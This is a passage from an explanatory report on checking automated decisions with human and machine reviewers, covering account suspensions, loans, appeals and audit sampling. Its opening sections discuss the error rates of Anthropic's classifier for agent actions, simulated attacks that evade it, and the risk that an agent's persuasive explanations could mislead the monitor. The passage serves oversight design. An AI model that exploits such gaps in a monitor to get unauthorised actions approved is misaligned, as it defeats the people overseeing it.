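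Anthropic's earlier tests show how the classifier balances missed dangers against false alarms. Its fast first stage errs toward blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first one flags.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Unauthorised risky actions missed | Simulated data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

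The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic later strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company. It then missed 7% of Apollo's simulated attacks, down from 12%.

Even an imperfect classifier can save reviewers a lot of time. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. At the combined error rates of the two stages, the classifier blocks 83 of the dangerous actions and about 400 harmless ones. At one minute each, a person could check all 483 blocked actions in about eight hours, while checking every action would take nearly 1,700 hours. In practice, the agent usually looks for a safer method after a block, and the software returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20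 in a session.

The 17 dangerous actions that the classifier misses still take effect. That may be acceptable if they delete files the user can restore, but not if one could destroy a company's only copy of its customer records. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### When models make the same mistakes

A machine reviewer can make fewer mistakes than a person and still be worse at correcting the first system. Suppose the organisation tests reviewers on 1,000 suspensions, 100 of them wrong. Leaving a wrongful suspension in place does 10 units of harm, and lifting a justified one does 1.

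| Reviewer | Wrongful suspensions missed | Justified suspensions lifted | Total mistakes | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 20 | 45 | 65 | 245 |
| Machine whose mistakes are unrelated to the first system's | 5 | 45 | 50 | 95 |
| Machine that repeats the first system's mistakes | 50 | 0 | 50 | 500 |

Accuracy alone can't distinguish between the two machines, because both are right 95% of the time. The person is right only 93.5% of the time, but the machine that repeats the first system's mistakes leaves half the wrongful suspensions in place and does about twice as much harm as the person.

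Research suggests that language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, and of another group of 349 models to about 12,000. When two models in the first group were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. In the second group, the figures were 42% and 13%.

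Using a second model from another company helps only a little. Other things being equal, two models from the same company chose the same wrong answer about 2 percentage points more often in the first set and 7 in the second. More accurate models also shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Upgrading both systems may therefore leave fewer mistakes, but both systems may make a larger share of them.

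These percentages don't carry over directly to yes-or-no decisions. If two systems are both wrong about whether to suspend an account, they must give the same answer. The organisation needs to know how many of the first system's mistakes the second one repeats. Kim and colleagues ran another experiment that comes closer to measuring this. They used some models to grade others and found that each grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

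Adding more models doesn't necessarily reduce errors. If three reviewers are each wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the vote is still wrong 10% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a result much closer to the second case. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

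At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Disagreement between models may therefore be more useful for escalating cases than for settling them by vote. An organisation that sent every disagreement to a person would catch most shared mistakes, as long as the models disagreed rarely enough for its reviewers to keep up.

Forecasting research also suggests that AI models make similar errors, but it is harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell together perfectly. Earlier research found a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but it may have used different kinds of question. When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so some of the correlation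 may come from the questions rather than the models.

An organisation can reduce the overlap by giving the second system different information. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations of them, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to approve a bad action. Including the explanations and the results of earlier actions made it worse at detecting unauthorised actions. An organisation could similarly give a machine reviewer of account suspensions each account's history but not the first system's score.

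### A person who can change the result

The fourth premise requires a named person who can reverse individual decisions and stop the machine from reviewing that class of decisions. A second model can't fill this role, however accurate it is. It also can't satisfy a law that requires human involvement, because a decision that one model makes and another confirms is still solely automated.

Meta promised to keep people in charge of appeals over disabled accounts, but later reports raise doubts about how well this works. In July 2026, Constantin reported in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that users who lost accounts by mistake often could appeal only through more AI. If the model that confirmed a suspension also decides the appeal, it will probably repeat its mistake. Employees said in November that it had become much harder to reach anyone who could reverse a decision, even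 for users who knew someone at the company.

Infobae reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. These counts include only cases the group documented, and they don't show that the decisions were wrong or that AI made them. Across all the platforms it monitored, the group documented replies to 98 of 296 reported appeals, and it isn't known whether a person wrote any of the replies. In June, the Oversight Board recommended more effective appeals, with human review of difficult cases.

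### A promotion test

An organisation can promote a class of cases to machine review, letting the machine's verdict stand without a person checking each case. It should first test the machine against its own reviewers on cases from that class. The sample should come from the cases that reviewers would receive, because those are harder than average.

A machine reviewer can begin by reviewing the same cases as people, without its verdicts taking effect. Neither sees the other's verdict or the first system's decision. When the verdicts differ, a panel of experienced reviewers decides which verdict was right without knowing which came from the machine. The panel has to be human because a third model might share the machine's mistakes.

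For a yes-or-no decision, the panel can find out whether the machine or the person makes fewer mistakes by judging only the cases where they disagree. When they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so those cases don't affect the comparison. Suppose they disagree on 160 of 2,000 cases, and the panel finds that the machine was right in 95 and the person in 65. The machine made 30 fewer mistakes, or 1.5 fewer per 100 cases, with a margin of error of about 1.2 either way. The panel should still check some of the cases where they agree, since any mistakes they both made will be among them.

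The organisation should count missed errors and wrongly overturned decisions separately and weight them by harm, both overall and for each language and each group of users who may be at particular risk. In 2024 the Oversight Board recommended that platforms continually evaluate how automated moderation performs for the most vulnerable users. It warned that poor language skills can lead a system to remove harmless content and miss harmful content. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, but that figure measures coverage, not accuracy in each language.

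Assessing the machine on a small group of cases takes a much larger sample than assessing it overall. If only 100 of the 2,000 cases are in Somali, they may include just eight disagreements, too few to support a conclusion. If the machine and people are equally good on Somali cases and disagree on 8% of them, the organisation needs about 1,600 such cases for an 80% chance of ruling out that the machine is more than 2 percentage points worse. The panel would have to judge only the 130 or so disagreements, but at 20 Somali cases a day the sample would take 80 days to collect. Until then, Somali cases should stay with people.

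If the machine passes, its verdicts can take effect for a random tenth of cases during a trial period. Eight weeks might be enough for suspensions, where mistakes usually show up quickly, but not for loans. The trial can reveal problems that the first comparison can't, because scammers have no reason to adapt to the machine until its verdicts take effect. People should keep reviewing a random sample of the machine's cases during and after the trial.

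The organisation also needs a written condition for returning the class to people. Meta's March announcement sets a condition for deploying a system but none for withdrawing it. Suitable conditions might be:

- the machine's error rate in any language rises more than 2 percentage points above the reviewers' rate;
- the supplier changes the model, or the organisation changes the rules it applies;
- nobody with the authority to stop the machine is available.

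After a change of model or rules, the machine can go back to reviewing cases alongside people until it passes the comparison again.

### How much capacity the machine adds

A promoted machine reviewer still creates work for people. Suppose it passes 5% of its cases to them because it is uncertain, and they recheck another 2% at random. At 12 minutes each, every case the machine reviews takes an average of 0.84 minutes of a person's time. People can therefore cover about 14 times as many cases as they could by reviewing every case themselves. If the uncertain cases take 30 minutes each, the multiple falls to about seven.

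With 12-minute checks, the 40 reviewers could fully review about 1,110 of the 2,400 suspensions and supervise the machine on the other 1,290. Giving the machine more cases would free some of their time, but it may be unwise to dismiss reviewers on that basis. If the machine fails a later test, all 2,400 cases go back to a team that can review 1,200. The organisation would then have to halve the number of suspensions that day, or cut it further if it had let reviewers go.

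## Appeals and audit samples: finding errors nobody reviewed

Deferral rules mostly send reviewers the cases that software is likely to get wrong. When the software is confident but wrong, its decision takes effect and nobody checks it. At the organisation with 40 reviewers, 90,000 of the 100,000 daily decisions are not reviewed. A mistake among them may be found if the affected person appeals, or if the case is drawn in an audit sample, a random selection of automated decisions that people review.

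### Outcomes that nobody sees

A lender finds out that it approved a bad loan when the borrower stops paying, but it never finds out that it refused a good borrower, because there is no loan to repay. If engineers retrain the model on the lender's own loans, it can learn from mistaken approvals but not from mistaken refusals.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising it for machine learning in 2017. Medical researchers had described a closely related problem, verification bias, in 1983. If only the patients whom doctors select receive a definitive test, estimates of how well doctors diagnose the disease can be wrong. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example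 of bail, where nobody learns whether a detained defendant would have turned up for trial. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists further examples from hiring, child welfare, financial auditing and content moderation.

The missing outcomes can leave a very wide range of possibilities. Suppose a lender approves 70% of applicants, and 5% of those borrowers default. The lender's records are then consistent with a default rate among all applicants of anywhere from 3.5%, if every refused applicant would have repaid, to 33.5%, if none would have.

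*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two assumptions that allow a single estimate instead of a range. Among cases that look the same in the records, the missing outcomes must resemble the observed ones, and every kind of case must have had some chance of having its outcome observed. A fixed cutoff breaks the second assumption, because applicants on the wrong side of it never get a loan. The usual statistical correction gives extra weight to borrowers who resemble the refused applicants, so it can't work if there are no such borrowers. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova warn in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain everything relevant.

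Differences between human decision-makers can help reveal mistaken refusals. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that one person may approve an applicant whom another would refuse. If a lender assigns applications to underwriters at random, it can see whether applicants approved by lenient underwriters, but whom stricter ones would have refused, repay their loans. A lender that replaces its underwriters with a single model loses this evidence.

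De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling some of the gaps with cases on which experts consistently agree. This is reasonable for an obviously forged payslip, but if the experts share a prejudice, their agreement would make that prejudice look like a fact.

The most direct remedy is to approve a few randomly chosen applicants whom the model would refuse. If a lender refuses 3,000 people a month, it could lend to 30 of them. If 40% of those defaulted, at a loss of €1,000 each, the experiment would cost about €12,000 a month. In the EU, the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 allows a loan only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay, so lenders could probably experiment only with applicants who pass that test but whom they would refuse for commercial reasons.

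Errors are easier to find in content moderation than in lending, because a reviewer can judge whether a removed post broke the rules. A reviewer who rereads a loan refusal can check whether it followed from the documents, but not whether the applicant would have repaid.

### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers complaints to a platform about its moderation decisions. According to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a platform must reverse a decision without undue delay if the complaint indicates that the content broke neither the law nor the platform's terms. The platform must also give the user a reasoned decision and information about other ways to seek redress. Appropriately qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not take them "solely on the basis of automated means" (copy published by the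 law firm Hannes Snellman).

The article doesn't require a person to read every complaint. A platform might let a model draft all the answers and have a supervisor check one in a hundred. It could claim that qualified staff supervise the process, but the other 99 answers would still be automated, which the second half of the rule seems to forbid. Griffin and Stallman, cited by Vargas Penagos, argue that the most relevant purposes of human involvement under the Act are to improve the system and to give users properly justified decisions. Checking one answer in a hundred does little for either purpose.

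A dissatisfied user can take the dispute to an independent settlement body under Article 21. According to the text of the Act from the Council of the EU, this is free or nearly free for the user, and the platform pays the fees if it loses. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 for a highly complex dispute, and its ruling isn't binding on either side. The ruling may come too late to help a user whose post was about a recent election, but it still gives the platform an outside opinion on its decision. Platforms must also report the outcomes of these disputes and how often they implemented them.

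The Act also protects complaint staff from abuse. If people frequently submit manifestly unfounded complaints, Article 23 requires the platform to warn them and then stop processing their complaints for a reasonable period.

### Refused credit

The Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers a right to human intervention when a lender's assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. Under Article 18, in the text from the Council of the EU, the borrower may:

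- obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing;
- put their own point of view to the lender;
- request a review of both the assessment and the lending decision.

A lender that refuses an application must tell the applicant without delay. If it used automated processing, it must also say so and mention the right to a human assessment and the procedure for contesting the decision.

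The word "involves" makes this right broader than Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. A lender whose underwriter carefully considers every refusal may fall outside Article 22, but if a model produced the score, the borrower can still demand a review under the directive. The directive also bars lenders from tying the pay of staff who assess creditworthiness to the number or proportion of applications they accept, which removes one incentive for the reviewer to favour a particular answer.

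The explanation has to be good enough to use in an appeal. Digital Policy Alert's *Court of Justice of the European Union issued ruling in lawsuit* summarises the February 2025 judgment in case C-203/22, in which the court held that people subject to automated credit assessments must receive an explanation that lets them understand and challenge the decision. An applicant who hears only "your score was too low" can't tell from that whether the lender has confused them with someone of the same name.

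Member states had to pass the necessary laws by 20 November 2025 and must apply them from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). Vixio's *Mapping EU Legislation* (2026) listed only six of the 27 as having fully transposed the directive by 20 February 2026: France, Slovakia, Denmark, Hungary, Italy and Finland. Slovenia had partly transposed it, seven countries were working on drafts, and Vixio knew of no progress in the other 13. The European Commission opened infringement proceedings against 23 member states for failing to notify it of full transposition, according to the Cypriot news agency CNA. The delays matter because borrowers generally can't enforce a directive against a private lender until national law includes it.

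These reviews can also supply some of the missing outcomes. When a reviewer overturns a refusal and the lender makes the loan, the loan's repayment record provides some evidence about a kind of applicant the model rejects. The evidence is incomplete because only some refused applicants ask for a review, and only the most convincing succeed.

### What appeal figures can show

According to the European Commission, appeals in the EU had led platforms to correct nearly 50 million moderation decisions by February 2026. That is a strong reason to offer appeals, but neither the number of appeals nor the share that succeed measures how well a system works.

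Suppose two decision classes have 10,000 refusals each. In the first, 1% are wrong and half of the people wrongly refused appeal. In the second, 10% are wrong but only 5% of the people wrongly refused appeal. Both produce 50 justified appeals. If reviewers uphold them all, 50 mistakes remain in the first class and 950 in the second. The appeal rate can also stay the same while decisions get worse, as it did at YouTube in spring 2020.

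A low reversal rate is just as ambiguous. It may mean that the original decisions were good or that the appeals repeated the original mistakes.

People may not appeal because they don't know that a platform has reduced their reach, don't understand the explanation, or don't think the post is worth the trouble. Someone who has lost an account may also have lost access to the appeal form. These obstacles probably don't affect everyone equally, so a group that struggles with the language of the form can file few appeals even if it suffers many errors.

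When an automated system wrongly fails to act, often nobody appeals. A bank customer whose money goes to a fraudster doesn't know that the software nearly flagged the transfer. The Oversight Board describes a Polish Facebook post that urged transgender people to kill themselves, using a picture of a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag and a phrase about curtains that hang themselves. Meta's automated systems failed to detect the meaning. The people such a post harms may never see it, and those who do may not know how to challenge a decision to leave it up.

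### The Oversight Board's case on disabled accounts

The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), published on 4 June, was its first decision about a disabled account. It upheld Meta's permanent ban on an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who had posted two pictures of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face.

Meta had not promptly reviewed either threat. The journalist got the company to act by complaining to employees she knew. Their first referral led Meta to remove a third post, which insulted her, and Meta found the threats only after their second. The Oversight Board observed that a user without such connections would have had no recourse. It said the delay was also unfair to the account's owner, who might have changed his behaviour if Meta had penalised him sooner.

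Meta disables billions of accounts a year, many of them for legitimate reasons, according to Oversight Board member McConnell in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*. The Board received more than 750 public comments that met its terms for submission. Most came from users who didn't understand why Meta had disabled their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Many said they had been unable to appeal, and some said Meta rejected their appeals within moments. The Board has no authority to hear appeals from these users. Because they chose to write, we can't tell from their comments how common wrongful bans are, but the comments do describe ways a wrongful ban can go uncorrected.

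Because the case was a pilot, the Board issued guiding principles for the industry instead of formal recommendations to Meta. Under these principles, companies should give detailed reasons, disclose the role of automation, and let users see the reasons and appeal even after they lose the account. Companies should also publish the number of disabled accounts in a form that readers can break down by region and language.

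The most important principle for routing is that an appeal has to change either the evidence or the decision-maker, because repeating the same automated process with the same inputs produces no new information. The Oversight Board asks companies to let users give written reasons and to prioritise human review in "edge cases", especially where a single violation can end an account.

That last principle has a weakness when software decides which appeals are edge cases. The software won't flag mistakes it made with high confidence, so the users who most need a human reviewer will get another automated refusal. A platform can reduce this risk by also sending human reviewers a random sample of the appeals that look straightforward.

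The Board also criticised the lack of intermediate penalties. The only penalty Meta applies before disabling an Instagram account is a block on live broadcasting, which many people never use. The Board suggested making an account read-only for a set period. If imposed wrongly, this would do less harm than a wrongful permanent ban, and it would end even if the user never appealed.

Meta welcomed the decision and said it would review the recommendations, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*. Earlier in 2026, Meta had launched an AI support assistant that helps users find out why their content was removed and track their appeals. The assistant makes the process easier to understand but doesn't determine who decides an appeal.

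### Reviewers reserved for appeals

If appeals share a queue with new cases, they are likely to wait longest when people most need them. A faulty rule causes more wrongful decisions and more appeals, and often also sends reviewers more doubtful cases. An organisation should therefore reserve some reviewers for appeals.

If people appeal 0.2% of the example organisation's 90,000 unreviewed decisions, it receives 180 appeals a day. At 12 minutes each, they take 36 hours, or the full working time of six reviewers. Reserving eight reviewers would leave room for busy days. On a normal day, the eight would have 12 hours to spare, enough to review 60 audit cases.

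Reviewing appeals is a good use of reviewers' time. If they spend 36 hours on 180 appeals and 30% succeed, they correct 54 errors. In the same time, they could review 180 deferred cases. If 10% of those were wrong and reviewers caught 80% of the errors, they would correct about 14. Appeals lead to more corrections because the people affected have already picked out likely mistakes, often using knowledge that the software lacks. However, errors in deferred cases may do more harm, so the organisation should compare the harm avoided as well as the number of corrections.

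As in a blind re-review, someone new to the case should decide the appeal without seeing the earlier verdict.

### Random samples and the rule of three

An audit can find mistakes that nobody complains about. In a simple random sample, every decision has the same chance of selection, including those in which the software was most confident. By contrast, U.S. Bank's tests of cases below its alert threshold covered only those near the cutoff.

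If a proportion p of decisions is wrong, the probability of finding no errors in a random sample of n decisions is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of finding no errors in n decisions falls to 5% when the error rate, p, is about 3 / n. Auditors who find no errors in n decisions can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3 / n, a result known as the rule of three.

If a sample of 3,000 decisions contains no errors, the error rate is probably below 0.1%. At 90,000 decisions a day, a rate of 0.1% would still mean 90 errors a day. Reviewing the sample at 6 minutes per case takes 18,000 minutes, which is more than the 14,400 minutes the 40 reviewers have between them each day.

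The rule assumes that auditors recognise every error they see. If they catch only a share d of errors, the limit rises to 3 / (n × d). The organisation's tests with planted errors measured d at different speeds, so it can work out the best way to spend the 18,000 minutes:

| Time per case | Decisions checked | Share of errors caught | Highest plausible error rate if auditors find none | Errors a day among 90,000 decisions |
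|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 3,000 | 30% | 0.33% | 300 |
| 12 minutes | 1,500 | 80% | 0.25% | 225 |
| 20 minutes | 900 | 90% | 0.37% | 333 |

A sample half the size gives a tighter limit if auditors have time to do the work properly. The true limits may be higher, because errors are much rarer in an audit than among deferred cases and people tend to miss rare errors. Planting errors in the audit would show how large this effect is.

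Auditors usually find some errors. If they check 3,000 decisions carefully enough to catch every error and find six, the estimated error rate is 0.2%, or 180 errors a day, with a 95% range of about 70 to 390. If all these errors could be appealed, the 54 successful appeals a day would correct about 30% of the estimated 180, although the true share could be anywhere from 14% to about 80%. The organisation needs both the audit results and the number of successful appeals to estimate this share.

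### Small groups and missed harm

A simple random sample contains few cases from small groups. If 2,000 of the 90,000 decisions concern speakers of one minority language, a sample of 3,000 will include only about 67 of them. Even if auditors find no errors in those 67, the error rate for that group could be as high as 4.5%.

Stratified sampling avoids this problem by dividing the decisions into groups, or strata, and drawing a random sample from each. The organisation could take 600 of its 3,000 checks from the minority language:

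| Group | Decisions a day | Sample | Errors found | Estimated error rate | Estimated errors a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority language | 2,000 | 600 | 30 | 5% | 100 |
| All other languages | 88,000 | 2,400 | 12 | 0.5% | 440 |

The correct estimate weights each group's error rate by its number of decisions, which gives 540 errors a day, or 0.6%. Dividing the 42 errors by the 3,000 checks gives 1.4%, which is far too high because the sample deliberately overrepresents minority-language cases.

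Strata can also separate cases where the system acted from cases where it did nothing. Without a sample of posts that stayed up, auditors would find wrongful removals but not missed threats. Harmful posts may be so rare that thousands of checks turn up only one or two, so a platform can give widely viewed posts a greater chance of selection and weight the results accordingly. Auditors also need to understand the posts they read, since someone who knows Polish only from a textbook could easily approve the post about the curtain.

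### Moving a class to a different route

An audit is useful only if the results can change how the organisation handles a class. The organisation should fix the error rate that triggers a change in advance, based on the harm. Suppose an unreviewed class makes 20,000 decisions a day, each error does 0.5 units of harm, and the organisation is willing to accept 50 units a day. The highest acceptable error rate is then

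50 / (20,000 × 0.5) = 0.5%

If staff check 1,000 random decisions from a class each month, the organisation could put the class under a cap whenever they find six or more errors. If the true error rate is 1%, they have about a 93% chance of finding that many in the first month. If the true rate is 0.3%, which is acceptable, the chance of a false alarm is about 8% a month. An organisation that audits 20 classes at that acceptable rate should expect one or two false alarms a month, so it may want to check a second sample quickly before making the cap permanent.

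A cap on this class would have to be strict, because sending even 10% of its 20,000 decisions to reviewers would take 400 hours a day at 12 minutes each, and the whole team has only 240. Managers therefore have good reason to find and fix the cause. Some errors call for more than a cap, whatever the error rate. If auditors find that a decision in a supposedly trivial class has cut off someone's only source of income, the organisation misjudged the stakes and should reserve such decisions for people.

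Returning the class to the unreviewed route should require stronger evidence than a good month. The organisation needs to be confident that the rate is below 0.5%, and the number of checks this takes depends on how many errors turn up:

| Errors found | Decisions needed for 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.5% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 600 |
| 1 | 950 |
| 2 | 1,260 |
| 3 | 1,550 |

If auditors catch only 80% of errors, each number has to be a quarter larger. Staff should draw the sample only from decisions made after the fix and choose its size in advance. If they can keep checking until the figures look good enough, they will eventually return some classes that are still unsafe.

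### Are audits worth the reviewers' time?

Auditing takes reviewers' time away from cases already known to be doubtful. Auditing 100 decisions a day at 12 minutes each takes 20 hours, about 8% of the team's time. If 0.2% of the audited decisions are wrong, the audit would find about one error every six days. Reviewing 100 deferred cases a day instead would correct about eight errors a day.

Audits are useful mainly because they find faults that affect many other cases, since reviewers could correct more errors directly by spending the time elsewhere. Giving up eight corrections a day means about 2,900 fewer a year. But if a faulty rule makes 100 wrong decisions a day and an audit finds it 30 days earlier than complaints would have, the audit prevents 3,000 errors. If the errors do equal harm, one such discovery makes up for a year of lost corrections.

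Audits may not be worthwhile in classes that run without review. These classes go unreviewed because mistakes in them are supposed to do little harm, whereas an error in a deferred case might do ten times as much. If so, the audits would need to prevent about 29,000 minor errors a year to be worthwhile. This is a good reason for smaller audits in low-stakes classes, since the first 300 checks can bring the highest plausible error rate down to 1%, but reducing it to 0.1% takes another 2,700. It is a weaker reason to drop audits altogether, because it depends on mistakes in these classes being minor and rare, which nobody can check without reviewing some of the decisions.

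Audits are also easier to postpone than live cases. An organisation can skip them for a day when a scam fills the queue and make them up the following week. It shouldn't skip them for months, because the conditions that overload reviewers, such as a new kind of fraud or a rushed rule change, also make unreviewed mistakes more likely.
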